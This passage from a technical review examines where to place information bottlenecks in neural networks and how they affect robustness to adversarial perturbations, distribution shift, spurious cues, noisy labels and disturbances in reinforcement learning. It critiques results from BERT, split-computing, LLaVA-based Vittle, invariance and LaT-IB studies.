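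Two experiments on SST-2 varied the strength of the late bottleneck. Narrowing it from 600 units improved accuracy under attack with little loss of clean accuracy, but the benefit disappeared when the layer became too narrow. Raising β from zero also helped at first and then hurt. In plots of the codes, positive and negative reviews formed separate clusters at β = 1, moved close together at β = 5 and had no clear boundary at β = 10. When the classes are this close, a small change to a review can push it into the other class, so too much compression can make a network easier to attack even before clean accuracy collapses.

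Under the standard objective, a code that carries no information is optimal at any β of 1 or more. But the classes in these experiments were still distinguishable at β = 5, probably because the penalty was on a different scale from the rate or because training stopped short of the optimum.

The most direct evidence about position comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers attached the bottleneck to different layers of BERT. Accuracy under attack and clean accuracy both rose as the bottleneck moved to higher layers. The researchers used a width of 100 and β = 1 throughout this experiment, whereas the scores in the table come from β = 0.1.

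The same β can compress different layers by different amounts. A penalty that suits the last layer may be far too strong at lower layers, where BERT has not yet separated the sentiment of a review from its wording. Clean accuracy was lower at those layers, which fits this explanation. A smaller β there might have narrowed the difference.

The bottleneck in this experiment may also have been leaky. The researchers describe its loss as a regulariser added to the total loss. If the bottleneck sat on a side branch from the lower layers, the final prediction could still use the uncompressed activations in the main path. The bottleneck would then affect the prediction only indirectly, by changing what those layers learn.

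### Tampering with activations in transit

In split computing, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. An intruder on the connection can alter the activations directly. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) measures how the damage depends on where the network is split. The attacks targeted 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. The table shows how often PGD changed the prediction.

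| Network and perturbation limit | Attack on the input | After block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ε = 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16, ε = 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-152, ε = 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152, ε = 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

Later activations were much harder to attack. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, also succeeded less often on later activations at the larger limit. Against ResNet-152, it succeeded on 94.7% of inputs but only 0.7% of activations after block 5.

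These networks had no bottleneck, so the results concern where to split a network, not where to compress it. They also concern changes to the representation in transit rather than changes to the image. A change to the image passes through every layer before the split, but a change in transit can grow only in the layers after the split, and few layers remain after block 5.

Two other differences make the late activations look safer. First, VGG16 has 32 times as many activations after its first block as after its last, and in the linear example by Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker's total effect on the output is proportional to the number of values the attacker can change. Second, activations have no fixed range, unlike pixels. If typical activations are ten times larger at one depth than at another, the same ε is ten times smaller relative to them, and the study did not rescale ε to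 match.

The paper also offers a theorem that deeper activations are more robust, but the result depends largely on its key assumption. The proof measures the distortion from an attack by how much label information is lost between two points in the network, and assumes the same loss for an early attack and a late one. For the early attack, this measurement starts from activations that the attacker has already altered, so it leaves out any label information the alteration itself destroyed. The network therefore ends up with less label information after the early attack, almost by definition. A real attacker can only make changes up to a certain size, and changes of equal size need not cause equal losses.

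A separate experiment did add a bottleneck after the third block of ResNet-152. With 12 channels, the network had 77.5% clean accuracy, compared with 78.3% for the original, and attacks on its activations succeeded less often. Narrowing the bottleneck to 3 channels lowered clean accuracy to 70.0%, and most attacks succeeded more often than with 12 channels. In the experiments with BERT, too, only moderate narrowing helped.

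### Bottlenecks at every layer

A designer who cannot decide where to put a bottleneck could put one at every layer. In *Layer-wise Learning of Stochastic Neural Networks with Information Bottleneck*, Nguyen and Choi (2017) gave each layer an objective with its own balance between rate and relevance. They proved that two successive layers cannot both reach their optimum unless the later layer keeps either all or none of the information that the earlier one holds about the input and the label.

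The theorem assumes that the input does not fully determine the label. If the input does fully determine it, a copy of the label is the best code for every layer at any β strictly between 0 and 1, and the conflict disappears. In most image datasets the input almost fully determines the label, though a real network's first layer cannot compute the label from the pixels.

Nguyen and Choi tried two compromises. One minimises a weighted sum of all the layers' objectives. The other trains the layers in order, so that each minimises its own objective given the previous layer's output. They tested both in a small network whose hidden units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous layer. The table shows accuracy on the first 1,000 MNIST test images under an untargeted Carlini and Wagner attack.

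| Network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no randomness | 0.0% |
| Random units, no bottleneck objective | 95.2% |
| One VIB layer after the hidden layers | 93.1% |
| Bottleneck at every layer, trained in order | 94.3% |
| Bottleneck at every layer, trained together | 96.0% |

Random units alone account for nearly all of the apparent protection. Training with all the layers' objectives together added 0.8 points, or eight images, which could be due to chance.

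Even the protection that randomness seems to provide is suspect. This attack normally has no limit on how much it can change an image, so any classifier should fail on almost every image. Accuracy above 90% therefore suggests that the random units kept the attack from finding changes that would fool the network. An attack that averages the gradient over many draws of the noise would be a stronger test.

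### How to isolate the effect of position

A better comparison would use the same architecture, initial weights and labels for every bottleneck position, including the input. In each run, the experimenter would insert a complete bottleneck at one position, with noise on all the activations and the same penalty on the rate, and train the whole network. None of the studies above tested fixed noise on the pixels, although randomized smoothing gives its guarantee there.

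The experimenter would also have to vary β separately at each depth and record the rate and clean accuracy. Comparing networks with equal rates would show whether the same amount of compression protects better at one depth than at another. Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy would show which position protects best, which is usually what a designer needs to know. The equal-rate comparison may be possible only over a limited range, since a bottleneck of 47 bits near the pixels could make ImageNet64 impossible to classify.

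Each depth would need a control with noise of the same relative size but no penalty on the rate. Otherwise, a benefit of noise could be mistaken for a benefit of compression, as nearly happened in the experiment with random units. Each setting would also need several training runs, because the robust accuracy of CEB networks varied widely between random seeds in the 2021 re-test.

The attacks would have to target each finished network directly, with the same limit on changes to the image. They should average gradients over the noise, restart many times, include a search without gradients, and try to match the code of an image from another class. Accuracy should fall to chance as the limit grows. Images made against a different network could serve as an additional test, but not the main one.

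Finally, the experimenter could measure how far a small change to the image shifts the code relative to the noise. In theory, this ratio determines a noisy bottleneck's robustness guarantee. If the ratio predicted robust accuracy at every depth, a designer could place the bottleneck based on other criteria, such as clean accuracy or the device's computing power, and train the encoder to keep the ratio small.

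## Distribution shift, spurious cues and wrong labels

Most errors in ordinary use come from causes other than an attacker, such as a blurry photograph, a typo in a question, a cow photographed on a beach, or a mislabelled training image. CEB brought modest gains on corrupted images, and later work has tried bottlenecks on much larger models and other kinds of problem. Compression seems to help with superficial changes to the input, but it can strengthen a network's reliance on a spurious cue, and it does little by itself to counter wrong labels.

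### A bottleneck inside a multimodal language model

*Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a bottleneck inside a model that answers questions about images. The method, Vittle, builds on LLaVA-v1.5, where an image encoder turns the picture into a series of tokens. A language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers then processes these tokens, followed by the question. Vittle adds two small networks after layer 24, one for image tokens and one for text tokens. They turn each token's activations into the means and variances of a noisy code.

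The penalty on the rate has a separate term for each kind of token:

D[p(z_v|x_v)‖r(z_v)] + D[p(z_t|x_v,x_t)‖r(z_t)],

where v stands for the image and t for the text. The language model processes tokens in order and the image comes first, so the image codes depend only on the image. The text codes depend on both, because each word can draw on the picture.

Oh and colleagues tried two priors r. The fixed prior is a standard normal distribution, as in an ordinary VIB. The learnable prior has a mean and variance that are learned during training and shared by all examples, so the codes can cluster wherever suits the training data.

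The 30 distribution shifts tested include 27 altered versions of LLaVA-Bench-COCO, a set of 90 image–question pairs. Nine versions change the image, for example with blur, fog or noise. Nine change the text, with typos, missing words or a translation into Arabic, Greek or Hindi, and nine change both. The other three shifts, LB-Wild, LB-Wilder and WV-Bench, are sets of unusual questions from real users. GPT-4o graded each answer against a reference answer, and a score of 100 means the two were equally good. A separate test, POPE, measures accuracy on questions about whether an object is present in an image.

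| Test | Ordinary training | Vittle, fixed prior | Vittle, learnable prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench-COCO, unaltered | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Altered images | 73.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Altered text | 72.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Both altered | 62.3 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| LB-Wild | 51.6 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| LB-Wilder | 156.9 | 166.1 | 168.8 |
| WV-Bench | 60.0 | 59.7 | 60.4 |
| POPE, unaltered | 87.0% | 87.8% | 87.7% |
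| POPE, altered images | 84.1% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Average of four standard benchmarks | 50.9 | 50.9 | 51.1 |

The gains are mostly small. The fixed prior did better on altered inputs and the learnable prior on unusual questions. Performance hardly changed on the standard benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning about images, but scores on the unaltered LLaVA-Bench-COCO questions fell by 1 to 2 points. With only 90 questions, differences of this size on any one version could be due to chance.

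The improvement recurred in other models. In Prism-7B, which has two image encoders and a different training procedure, the fixed prior raised the score with both inputs altered from 53.8 to 63.2. In a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, it raised this score only from 64.6 to 65.3. Training with Vittle takes about a fifth longer, but the time to answer a question barely changes.

### Which layers worked

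Oh and colleagues tried the bottleneck after layers 8, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 of the 32-layer model. At layers 8, 16 and 20, the language-modelling loss did not converge, so they had results only for the last three. Layers 24 and 28 both did better than layer 31, with layer 24 best on POPE and layer 28 best on LLaVA-Bench-COCO.

They suggest that an earlier bottleneck interferes with simple features, such as syntax, that later layers need. A bottleneck just before the output may disrupt the formatting of the answer. In the BERT experiments, by contrast, accuracy kept rising as the bottleneck moved to later layers. But BERT only had to classify a review, whereas LLaVA has to write a response one token at a time.

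The comparison does not show which layer gives the most robustness, because Oh and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on unaltered questions and kept the altered ones for the final test. A gentler bottleneck, with a smaller β or less noise, might still work at the early layers where theirs failed. The image and text bottlenecks were also always at the same depth in the comparison, although the image tokens have already been through a separate encoder and may tolerate earlier compression.

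### Activations that bypass the penalty

Vittle's later layers do not receive the noisy code z̃ alone. They receive its average with the original activations z:

ẑ = (z + z̃)/2.

During training, the weight on the code rises gradually from zero to 0.5. When Oh and colleagues let it rise to 0.75 or 1, training failed to converge.

The penalty covers only z̃, so the original activations bypass it. If the penalty reaches zero with the fixed prior, the code is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the later layers receive half the original activations plus half the noise. An activation with a standard deviation of 10 still carries about 3.3 bits through that noise. Each token has 4,096 activations, so up to 13,600 bits per token could pass while the measured penalty is zero. The objective also doesn't stop training from enlarging the original activations, which would let even more through.

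A strict limit on the rate therefore can't explain the gains. Training with noise is a more likely cause, because the later layers have to learn to give the same answer when their input varies a little. The added networks also increase the parameter count by 1.5%, which might help slightly.

The experiments offer some support for each explanation. On altered text, giving the code a weight of 0.1 raised the score from 72.3 to 73.1, and a weight of 0.5 gave 73.0, so the benefit did not grow with the weight. On POPE with altered images, accuracy rose steadily with the weight, and a larger β also helped on unaltered POPE. But a rival method that trains the model to reconstruct the image, and so to keep more visual information, reached 84.7% on altered POPE images, close to Vittle's 85.0%. That method did worse than Vittle on altered LLaVA-Bench-COCO questions. Every run used a positive β, so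 the study does not show what the noise and averaging would achieve without a penalty.

### The robustness bound

Oh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They measure how much information a model's answers share with the inputs, subtract the same quantity for the reference answers, and compare this difference between the training distribution P and a new distribution Q. They call the result the effective mutual information difference, or EMID. A higher value means that the model's performance deteriorates more on Q. Their bound has the form

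EMID ≤ H·(√J_v + √J_t + √Δ) + (entropy terms).

Here H is a constant related to the entropy of the answers. J_v and J_t are the Jensen–Shannon divergences between the codes under P and under Q, for image and text respectively. This divergence is a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. Δ measures how much the inputs behind the same code still differ between P and Q. Oh and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls all codes towards the prior, which shrinks J_v and J_t and so tightens the bound.

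They leave Δ out of this argument because it cannot affect the answer once the code is known. But Δ is still part of the bound, and their own proof shows that

2J(inputs) = 2J(codes) + Δ.

The left side depends only on the data, so reducing the divergence between codes increases Δ by a matching amount, and compression cannot make this bound lower than the equivalent bound on the uncompressed inputs. The penalty also applies only to training inputs, so it does not ensure that a blurred image has a code near the prior.

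The measurements only partly fit the argument. Across the 27 altered sets, the fixed prior reduced the average divergence between representations from 0.068 to 0.047, but EMID fell only from 0.026 to 0.025. The learnable prior reduced EMID further, to 0.021, even though it gave smaller gains than the fixed prior on these altered questions.

### A background that predicts the animal

A blurred photograph of a cow still shows the cow's outline. A spurious cue is a harder problem for compression than blur, because it counts as relevant under the objective. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the background, grass or sand, matches the animal in 90% of the photographs. Many of the animals are far away or partly hidden, so the outline identifies them only 80% of the time. Errors from the outline are independent of errors from the background, and each feature takes one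 bit to encode.

| What Z keeps | Rate (bits) | Relevance (bits) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | 0.278 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
| Background | 1 | 0.531 | 0.431 | **0.331** |
| Outline and background | 1.827 | 0.636 | **0.453** | 0.271 |

At β = 0.1, keeping both features is the best of the three options. At β = 0.2, keeping only the background scores higher, so stronger compression has removed the animal's outline and kept the grass or sand behind it. In a region where most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass, this network will be wrong most of the time. A network that kept only the outline would still be right 80% of the time.

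Moving the bottleneck to another layer does not solve this, because rate and relevance are both estimated from the training photographs, where the background predicts the label at every depth.

Depth can, however, change how many bits each feature takes to encode. Suppose the outline now determines the animal perfectly, but only through two features that are each uninformative about the animal on their own, like the bits in the earlier parity example. An encoder near the pixels that can't combine them has to use 2 bits to keep 1 bit of relevance, for a score of 1 − 2β. The background scores 0.531 − β, which is higher when β is above about 0.47. After enough layers to combine the two features, the outline takes only 1 bit and scores higher than the background at every β. In this case, an early bottleneck could keep the background cue that a late one would drop.

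### Compression with invariance

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proposed combining compression with invariance. They assume that the training data come from several environments, such as different places, and that the cue is more reliable in some than in others. A representation is invariant if the same classifier on top of it is the best one in every environment. A classifier that relies on a misleading background usually fails this test because the best weight for the background varies from place to place.

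An invariant classifier can still use a spurious cue, and compression can remove it. Suppose the outline always determines the label and scores +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, while the background scores +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A classifier that adds the outline's score to half the background's score is right on every training photograph in every environment, so it counts as invariant. But if a new place has a background that scores −3, a cow gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier labels it a camel. Compression favours removing the background because the background adds variation to the output without adding any information about the label.

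Ahuja and colleagues train a network by minimising

Σ over environments of [loss + λ‖∇_w loss‖² + γ Var(output)].

The middle term enforces invariance approximately. It multiplies the network's output by a number w, set to 1, and adds a penalty for each environment where changing w would reduce the loss. The last term compresses by penalising variance as a proxy for entropy, since a normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Like HSIC, variance depends on scale, so penalising it does not limit the number of bits.

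Their theorem covers two situations. In the first, the useful features determine the label except for random flips that are equally common everywhere. Compression then finds a classifier that works in every new environment, with or without the invariance term, under these conditions:

- the useful features determine the label through a linear rule, and there is a gap between the classes;
- the useful features are bounded, and every value that they take in new environments also occurs in training;
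- in training, the cue is a linear function of the useful features plus independent, bounded noise.

The cue can take any value in the new environments. Ordinary training and invariance alone both fail under the same conditions. The second condition is essential because no deterministic method can guarantee success if the useful features can also take new values.

In the other situation, the cue contains information about the label that the useful features lack, as in the example with partly hidden animals. The theorem for this situation covers linear regression rather than classification. Compression alone fails, while invariance succeeds with or without compression but requires more than 2d training environments, where d is the number of input values. For raw CIFAR-10 images, that would be more than 6,144 environments.

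The table shows accuracy on four image datasets. In the two coloured versions of MNIST, colour predicts the label during training, but this relationship changes at test time. The useful features determine the label only in the first version. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals from different locations, and the COCO task also involves misleading backgrounds.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Compression | Invariance | Both |
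|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, digit determines label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, noisy labels | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The MNIST results follow the theory. On the noisy version, compression alone raises accuracy by 33 points to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing because the task has two classes. The network had stopped following the colour but had not learned to use the digit. On Terra Incognita, the differences between the last three methods are within the reported variation.

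Using both the invariance and compression terms is safe in theory because it covers both situations, but it was less reliable in practice. On COCO, adding invariance to compression lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. In an artificial cow-and-camel task, the combined method made no errors with three training environments but had a 43% error rate with six, compared with 2% for compression alone. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the COCO result to the choice of settings. A designer who knows how people labelled the images can choose between the terms more confidently. If annotators could see each animal clearly, the outline probably determines the label, and compression is more useful than invariance.

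### Wrong labels

Wrong labels pose a similar problem, because the relevance term rewards a network for predicting the labels it receives, including the wrong ones. Some errors are predictable from the image, such as when annotators mistake cats for dogs. Random errors aren't predictable on new images, but a large encoder can still memorise them in the training set, where each image has one recorded label.

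Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, observed two failures, collapse and memorisation. When trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels corrupted at random, an ordinary residual network reached 79.4% accuracy, but VIB with β = 0.01 collapsed to 10.0%, no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues found that noisier labels cause collapse at a smaller β. But the exact objective should still have worked here with a β of about 0.2, so the approximation or the training process probably contributed. The memorisation occurred on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, where the accuracy of a graph version of the bottleneck fell from 69.5% after 20 passes through the training data to 55.1% after 100.

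Their remedy, LaT-IB, uses two encoders and one decoder. The code S is meant to represent the correct labels and T the errors. The objective, with X as the input, is

maximise I(Y;S,T) − β I(X;S,T) − γ I(S;T|Y).

The last term discourages S and T from repeating each other's information once the label is known. Nothing in this formula determines which code gets the correct labels, because S and T have identical roles. The training procedure has to settle that in three phases:

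1. The S encoder trains on all the data, since networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones.
2. A selector picks out examples that look correctly labelled, where S agrees with the given label and the two codes are similar, and examples that look wrongly labelled, where the opposite holds. S trains on the first group and T on the second. A smaller, uncertain group trains both, with the network's own predictions as labels.
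3. Both encoders train on the full objective. For each example, only the smaller of their two prediction losses counts, so T can account for a wrong label without forcing S to learn it.

The table compares accuracy on datasets with real annotation errors. For CIFAR-10N, three people labelled each image. The "majority" column uses their majority vote, and the "worst" column uses a wrong label wherever any of them gave one. Huang and colleagues used ELR+ and ProMix, existing methods for learning from noisy labels, to clean the data before training a VIB.

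| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 86.1% | 73.8% | 53.3% | 76.3% |
| ELR+, then VIB | 92.7% | 86.7% | 61.1% | 85.9% |
| ProMix, then VIB | 92.4% | **91.2%** | **63.9%** | 85.5% |
| LaT-IB | **94.2%** | 88.0% | 63.6% | **88.5%** |

LaT-IB was much better than plain VIB on every dataset. But cleaning the labels with ProMix first was 3.3 points better than LaT-IB on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N and about equal on CIFAR-100N. Huang and colleagues present a theorem to argue that cleaning first is inherently inferior, but it only gives a minimum for how often the two approaches disagree and doesn't show which one is right. That minimum also depends on how uncertain the cleaned labels are given the data. A deterministic cleaning method has no such uncertainty, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it.

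On Pubmed, another citation network, LaT-IB had 72.2% accuracy with 40% of the labels changed at random, compared with 62.7% for the graph bottleneck. It also led with clean labels, 75.0% to 71.6%, so about a third of its advantage with noisy labels may be unrelated to the noise.

LaT-IB's protection against wrong labels more likely comes from sorting the examples and giving the errors their own encoder than from the compression term. A large β made training collapse, and accuracy improved as β fell.

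Huang and colleagues also attacked the image networks with FGSM. On CIFAR-10N with majority labels, LaT-IB had 69.4% accuracy at ε = 0.05 and 49.6% at ε = 0.2, compared with 52.3% and 36.6% for VIB. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger ε is more than six times the usual 8/255. Accuracy near 50% at that size suggests that this one-step attack missed many errors, as it did in the original VIB tests on MNIST.

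### Limiting what an agent observes

A robot or a simulated driver makes a series of decisions, so it can use earlier observations to predict later ones. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, built a bottleneck around this fact. At each step, an encoder turns the observation s into a code z, and a second network predicts the same code from the previous code and action a. The information cost is

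log p(z_t|s_t) − log m(z_t|z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where m is the prediction. In an ordinary VIB, m would be a fixed prior. Here an observation that the agent has predicted well costs almost nothing, and only surprises use up the budget.

The method subtracts this penalty from the agent's reward, so training changes the agent's behaviour as well as its representation. Unlike a classifier, the agent can influence which inputs it receives. In a driving simulation, agents with tighter limits on information overtook fewer cars and left longer gaps, because driving close to another car requires precise information about its position.

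On a simulated walking task with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned a return of 3,562. A VIB with a recurrent network, which can also remember the past, earned 1,978, and the other VIB methods about 530. Eysenbach and colleagues then tested agents under several disturbances:

- When observations were missing at random, the agent substituted its own predictions and lost less reward than agents with separately trained prediction models.
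- When an adversary altered the observations or the state of a simulated four-legged robot, agents with smaller budgets earned more. Attacks on the robot's state flipped it over when its policy used 3 bits or more per observation, while robots with smaller budgets stayed upright.
- When the robot became heavier or the ground more slippery, compressed policies coped better than an uncompressed one.

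Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent with a total budget of C nats loses at most a fraction √(C/2) of the maximum return if it stops observing and relies on its predictions. This guarantee is useful only for very small budgets. At 0.3 bits per observation, C reaches 2 nats after about ten observations, and the bound then allows a loss of 100%. The main drawback of compression is a lower reward in the environment where the agent trained, which they consider probably unavoidable. They don't claim that compression is the best way to make an agent robust.

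*Multimodal Information Bottleneck for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Sensors* (2024) compresses a robot's camera images and its readings of its own body into a joint code, and trains that code to help predict the next one. Earlier methods compressed each kind of observation separately.

A recent robot-arm experiment shows that a penalty on information can remove information the task needs. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced each camera view from 256 image tokens to 48 before a small network chose the robot's actions. This raised the average success rate on the LIBERO benchmark of simulated tasks from 83.2% to 97.0%. Adding a variational bottleneck to the 48 tokens cut success on LIBERO-Goal, the part of the benchmark where the robot relies most on the instruction, from 95.8% to 33.0%.

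Chen and colleagues found that the penalty had suppressed the use of the instruction to select tokens. The 48-token limit left this selection intact, but it did not limit the number of bits, because each token is a list of continuous numbers. LIBERO tests the robot under the same conditions as its training demonstrations, so the experiment measures any performance lost to compression but not any robustness gained.
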